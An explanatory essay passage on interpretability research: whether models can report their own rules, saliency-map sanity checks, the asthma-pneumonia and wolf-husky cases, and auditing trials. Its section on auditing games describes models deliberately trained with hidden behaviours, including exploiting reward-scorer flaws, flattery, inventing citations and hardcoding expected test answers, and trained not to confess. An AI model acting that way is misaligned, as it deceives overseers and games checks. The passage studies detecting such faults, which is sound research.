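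ArticulateRules can't show whether a model is reporting its rule or guessing it from the examples, which the model can see. Loo and colleagues' experiment can't either, because the model's labels may be based on the rule it stated. Comparing a model with outside explainers, as Li and colleagues did, is more informative. If an outsider with the same information explains the model equally well, the explanation doesn't require inside access. A model that outperforms outsiders is weaker evidence that inside access is needed, since it can do so by imagining its own answers.

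Changing the internal activity directly gives better evidence. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model that a thought might have been planted in its activity. When they added the "lightning" direction while the model read the question, it named lightning as the thought. The word appeared neither in the text the model was given nor earlier in its reply, so the model could not have guessed it from either. But this shows access to a single concept, which is much simpler than a rule.

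### What would settle the question

A convincing experiment would use rules that researchers had put into the model themselves and that its ordinary answers don't reveal. For cats and dogs, it could work like this:

1. Train one language model to sort written descriptions by the animal's muzzle and another to sort them by whether there is a sofa. Confirm this with descriptions in which the two cues conflict.
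2. Choose ordinary descriptions in which the cues agree, so that both models give identical answers.
3. In a new conversation with no examples, ask each model what it relies on.
4. Show the answers from step 2 to other models and ask them the same question about each classifier.
5. Retrain each classifier to use the other cue, and ask again.

The outside models could not tell the two classifiers apart. If the classifiers' reports identified the right cue and changed after retraining, the classifiers would have information about themselves that their ordinary answers don't contain. Researchers would also have to keep explanations of these rules out of the training data, because otherwise a correct report might only be memorised.

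Even a classifier that correctly reports its rule might have inferred it by imagining a dog on a sofa and noticing that it would answer "cat". Ruling this out requires two methods that give the same answer to every possible question, like the two ways of adding 36 and 59. Researchers could train one model to add by carrying and another to combine an estimate with a final digit, check their internal steps, and ask each how it adds. Neither model could work out its method from its answers, real or imagined, because both methods produce the same totals. If each model correctly described its own method, that would be strong evidence of a true report. If both described carrying the 1, they would probably be repeating what people write about addition.

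A model could also have access to its rule but lack the words for it, as it might with the faint patterns behind adversarial examples. It could still show the rule by changing an input. Doi and colleagues asked each model to edit one word of a text to change the model's own answer, and training raised the larger model's success rate on positive and negative texts from 30.3% to 59.5%. A system that works with pictures could try the same with a photograph of a cat, changing as little as possible to make itself answer "dog".

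## Do explanations find faults that testing misses?

An accurate description of a network's rule would be of little use to a shelter or a hospital if ordinary tests already revealed where the network fails. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2015 that when datasets are enormous, researchers can "place faith in empirical success" instead of trying to interpret their models, according to the science magazine Nautilus. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and on this view people can likewise trust a classifier that has worked in enough tests.

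The opposing view is that no test can separate two rules that agree on every test item. Nautilus describes a circuit that Adrian Thompson of Sussex University evolved by computer in 1996 to tell two audio tones apart. It worked almost perfectly but relied on faint electromagnetic interference between neighbouring components. The same layout failed completely on another batch of components, or when the room temperature changed. Tests on the original components at the original temperature could not have exposed these failures.

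Thompson could have tested a second batch of components earlier. A tester can always add an item on which two rules give different answers, but has to think of it first. The argument for explanations is that they help with this by suggesting what to test.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example comes from a project in the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a neural network gave a patient who died a higher predicted risk than a patient who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum.

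Another program in the project was less accurate but wrote its model as readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that the team asked the project's doctors about the rule. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

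Accuracy on held-back records could not reveal this fault, because the asthmatic patients in those records had also received intensive care. Suppose 5% of them died, but 25% would have died at home. A model that predicts a 5% risk of death has an average cross-entropy loss of about 0.20 on these patients. The 25% risk is the relevant one for deciding whom to admit, but correcting the model to predict it would make the test result worse, raising the loss to 0.34.

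A drug trial avoids this problem by assigning treatment at random, which would rarely be ethical here. The comparison with medicines therefore doesn't hold for this model. The test measured how well the model predicted deaths under existing care, but doctors needed to know what would happen if they changed the care. Caruana (2022) notes in slides for a talk that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, which only wants to predict outcomes under existing care.

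The project's members rejected the neural networks and chose logistic regression. They knew how to fix the asthma problem in a network, for example by retraining without that input, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed, such as a lower predicted risk for pregnant women if they also received extra care.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on the records of 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up 56 terms, and a doctor can view each term as a graph of one measurement or a pair. It learned the asthma pattern again, and a doctor could correct it by redrawing one graph. The graphs also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, perhaps for the same reason. The earlier project had missed both patterns. On this dataset, the readable model was slightly more accurate than the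 random forests and boosted trees it was compared with.

This is strong evidence that a model with a good test score can still have learned a dangerous rule, but weaker evidence that only an explanation can find such a rule. A tester could have changed "asthma" from no to yes for a few hundred patients and seen a network's predicted risk fall. The model had 46 inputs, so repeating this for every input would have taken little time. With either method, a doctor would still have had to recognise which results were dangerous.

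### Wolves, huskies and snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice a bad rule. They deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which all the wolves but none of the huskies were on snow. On 60 more photographs, it answered "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise.

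The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, including a husky on snow that it called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. They then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME. LIME hides different parts of a picture, records how the answer changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to find which parts mattered most.

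| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but there was no comparison group. Answering the same questions twice might have made some students more suspicious. Nobody saw explanations of a good classifier, so the study can't show whether trust in one would have fallen too. Twelve students had also thought of snow from the classifier's answers alone, after seeing only two mistakes. Seeing a few more huskies on snow would probably have alerted most of the others.

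A second experiment in the same paper is closer to a real choice between classifiers. One text classifier scored 94.0% on its test set and another scored 88.6%, but on newly collected web pages the first scored only 57.3% and the second 69.0%. The first had relied on features such as authors' names. After seeing explanations of both, people without expertise in machine learning usually picked the second, even though the first had the higher test score. Testing on the new web pages also exposed the difference, but it took more work than using explanations because Ribeiro and colleagues had to collect 1,638 pages.

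### Saliency maps and scrambled weights

For photographs, people often use saliency maps. The simplest kind colours each pixel by the gradient, the same g values that guide an adversarial attack. There are several variations:

- **Gradient times input** multiplies each value by the pixel's own value.
- **Integrated gradients** averages the gradient over a series of pictures between a blank one and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two.
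- **SmoothGrad** averages the maps from many noisy copies of the picture.
- **Guided backpropagation** replaces negative values with zero at each rectifier as it works back through the network.
- **GradCAM** uses the gradient for the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels, which gives a coarser map.

A saliency map can look convincing because it resembles the picture. Suppose the score is 2·x1 − x2, where the pixels x1 and x2 have values 0.5 and 0. The gradient is (2, −1), and gradient times input is (1, 0). If the weights change to −3 and 4, the gradient becomes (−3, 4) and gradient times input becomes (−1.5, 0). The black pixel gets zero whatever the weights are, so a gradient-times-input map tends to trace the bright parts of a picture even if the network has learned nothing.

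Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this worry by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and comparing the maps before and after. Scrambling the weights destroys the learned rule, so a map that explains the rule should change. Gradient and GradCAM maps did change, but guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same, as did maps that combined it with GradCAM. Integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after several layers of scrambling, although the pattern of positive and negative values soon became unrelated to the original.

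In another test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks memorised for the training pictures but could only guess for new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence, much as someone would expect from a network that could read digits.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the task. If a picture contains one object, nearly any map will highlight it. The paper instead used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. That is a good reason not to reject the method on the 2018 result alone. But photographs of pets usually contain one animal, so the original test is more relevant to them.

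### Cues that nobody suspects

Snow in a photograph is easy to notice, and the students had seen two mistakes that pointed to it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the user has no such hint. They added a false cue (a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to one category of training pictures. To confirm that each faulty network used the cue, they added it to pictures from other categories. This changed the answer more than 85% of the time for the faulty networks and less than 10% of the time for the sound ones.

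For the tag, the researchers compared each saliency map with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 is identical. These are the results for networks that identified dog breeds, on pictures that contained the tag:

| Method | Network that used the tag | Network that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
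| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag about equally well whether or not the network used it, so a user could learn almost nothing from a highlighted tag about whether the network relied on it. The difference between the two cases was larger for X-rays of hands. With the blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed the fault.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some people were warned about possible false cues. Besides SmoothGrad, the study included TCAV, which measures how much an answer depends on a concept the user specifies, and a method that shows the training pictures that most influenced an answer. The table gives median ratings.

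| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

As Adebayo and colleagues conclude, no explanation led people to reject the faulty network without a warning. But with SmoothGrad or TCAV, its median rating was one point lower than the sound network's, while people with no explanation rated the two equally. The explanations seem to have made people less sure of the faulty network without showing them what was wrong. Its median rating fell below 3 only among people who had both a warning and TCAV.

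*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may help detect unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation do this.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

Researchers have since run similar tests, called auditing games, on language models. One team trains a model to have a hidden fault, and another tries to find the fault without being told what it is. In a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. But the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so their success doesn't show how much examining the model's internals helped.

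People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviours, 14 in all, such as flattery or inventing citations. Half the versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it, and all were then trained not to confess. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

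With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful tools didn't use the audited model's internals. One had another model write many text openings and showed the agent how the audited model continued them, which raised the success rate to 58.0%.

Tools that used the model's internals gave mixed results. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by more than 3 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they did help the agent detect one model's bias against regulating AI. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with each of two tools that only prompted the model in new ways.

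The agent failed partly because it didn't know how to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder returned entries about the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that a more capable investigator might do better, so the low success rates partly reflect the limits of Haiku 4.5.

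It's also unclear whether planted faults resemble natural ones. Narrow training can leave traces that make a fault easier to find, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that a tool that helps on models trained this way may not help with behaviour that develops naturally.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Researchers can use a network's internals with far fewer resources by training a linear probe on labelled examples of what they want to detect. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared probes on raw activity with probes on the entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, mainly under difficult conditions, including data that differed systematically from the training data. Probes on the dictionary entries did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve results. The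 dictionary also helped expose false cues and bad labels in the datasets, but simpler methods did about as well.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested the probes on kinds of requests missing from the training data. Simple probes on raw activity did better than probes limited to dictionary entries, and the team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders.

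These comparisons are fair tests of how well a method detects something a researcher has already named, because a probe needs labelled examples. They are a less fair test of the main hope for dictionaries, which is that someone browsing the entries could find a cue nobody suspected. The result for bias against AI regulation is an example, but a single success that other tools surpassed isn't much support.

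### The cost of each approach

When people know roughly what to look for, few methods find faults better than targeted tests. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict outcomes for stroke patients and made three faulty copies of each. One kind of fault reversed the effect of a known risk factor, much like the asthma rule. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, audited every model three times without being told which were faulty. It could only submit data for made-up patients and receive the predictions.

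GPT-6 Astra found the fault in 69 of 72 attempts, typically in about 16 minutes. A script that the researchers wrote for these kinds of fault found all 24 faults. The comparison favours the script, which had a list of the established risk factors, but GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of fault. Neither result shows what happens with an unexpected kind of fault.

GPT-6 Astra also raised many false alarms. It listed an average of 17 problems for each sound model. Across all the models, 60% of the reports that a program could check failed. Most of those described real effects that were too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the program couldn't find in the model. GPT-6 Astra also did poorly at finding medical surprises like the asthma pattern. Of 601 unexpected relationships it read from the sound models, 11% held in later patients, compared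 with 6% of random pairs.

For photographs, the amount of targeted testing needed depends mainly on how many cues a tester has to consider. Suppose adding a sofa changes a classifier's answer on 10% of photographs. The chance that its answers stay the same on all 44 edited photographs is 0.9^44, or about 1%, so 44 are nearly always enough to detect the effect. Checking 200 possible cues this way takes 8,800 edited photographs, which a program could produce in a day. Checking every pair of those cues takes about 876,000.

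An explanation that narrows the list to ten cues reduces the work to 440 photographs, provided the real cue is among the ten. If the real cue is missing half the time, a tester who checks only those ten will miss half the faults. Explanations are therefore most useful when there are many possible cues or the cues are hard to test, and least useful for a model with 25 or 46 named inputs, where a program can vary them all.

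### A trial with dummy explanations

A trial designed like a drug trial could measure whether explanations add anything to testing:

1. One team trains a large number of cat-and-dog classifiers and plants a false cue in half of them. The cues are of many kinds, and the team doesn't announce them.
2. Other people audit the classifiers with a fixed budget of time and computing. A computer assigns each audit at random to one of three groups: tests alone, tests with explanations of that classifier, or tests with explanations taken from a different classifier.
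3. Each auditor either approves the classifier or names a cue and predicts which edits to a photograph will change the answer. A program makes the edits and checks.

The dummy explanations matter because any highlighted picture might make people look harder, as may have happened with the wolves and huskies. The fault-free classifiers are needed to count false alarms.

The trial would have to be large. If tests alone find 35% of the faults and real explanations raise this to 50%, the trial needs about 170 faulty classifiers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With three groups and an equal number of sound classifiers, the total is about 1,000 classifiers. Auditing a few classifiers many times would be a poor substitute, since Liu and Yang found that the three audits of a faulty model either all caught the fault or all missed it.

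Planted cues might still be easier to find than natural ones. The organisers could add ordinary classifiers and ask the auditors to predict where each will fail, such as on photographs taken at night or from a particular shelter. They would collect those photographs only after the auditors had submitted their predictions, so neither the auditors nor the classifiers' builders could have tested on them.
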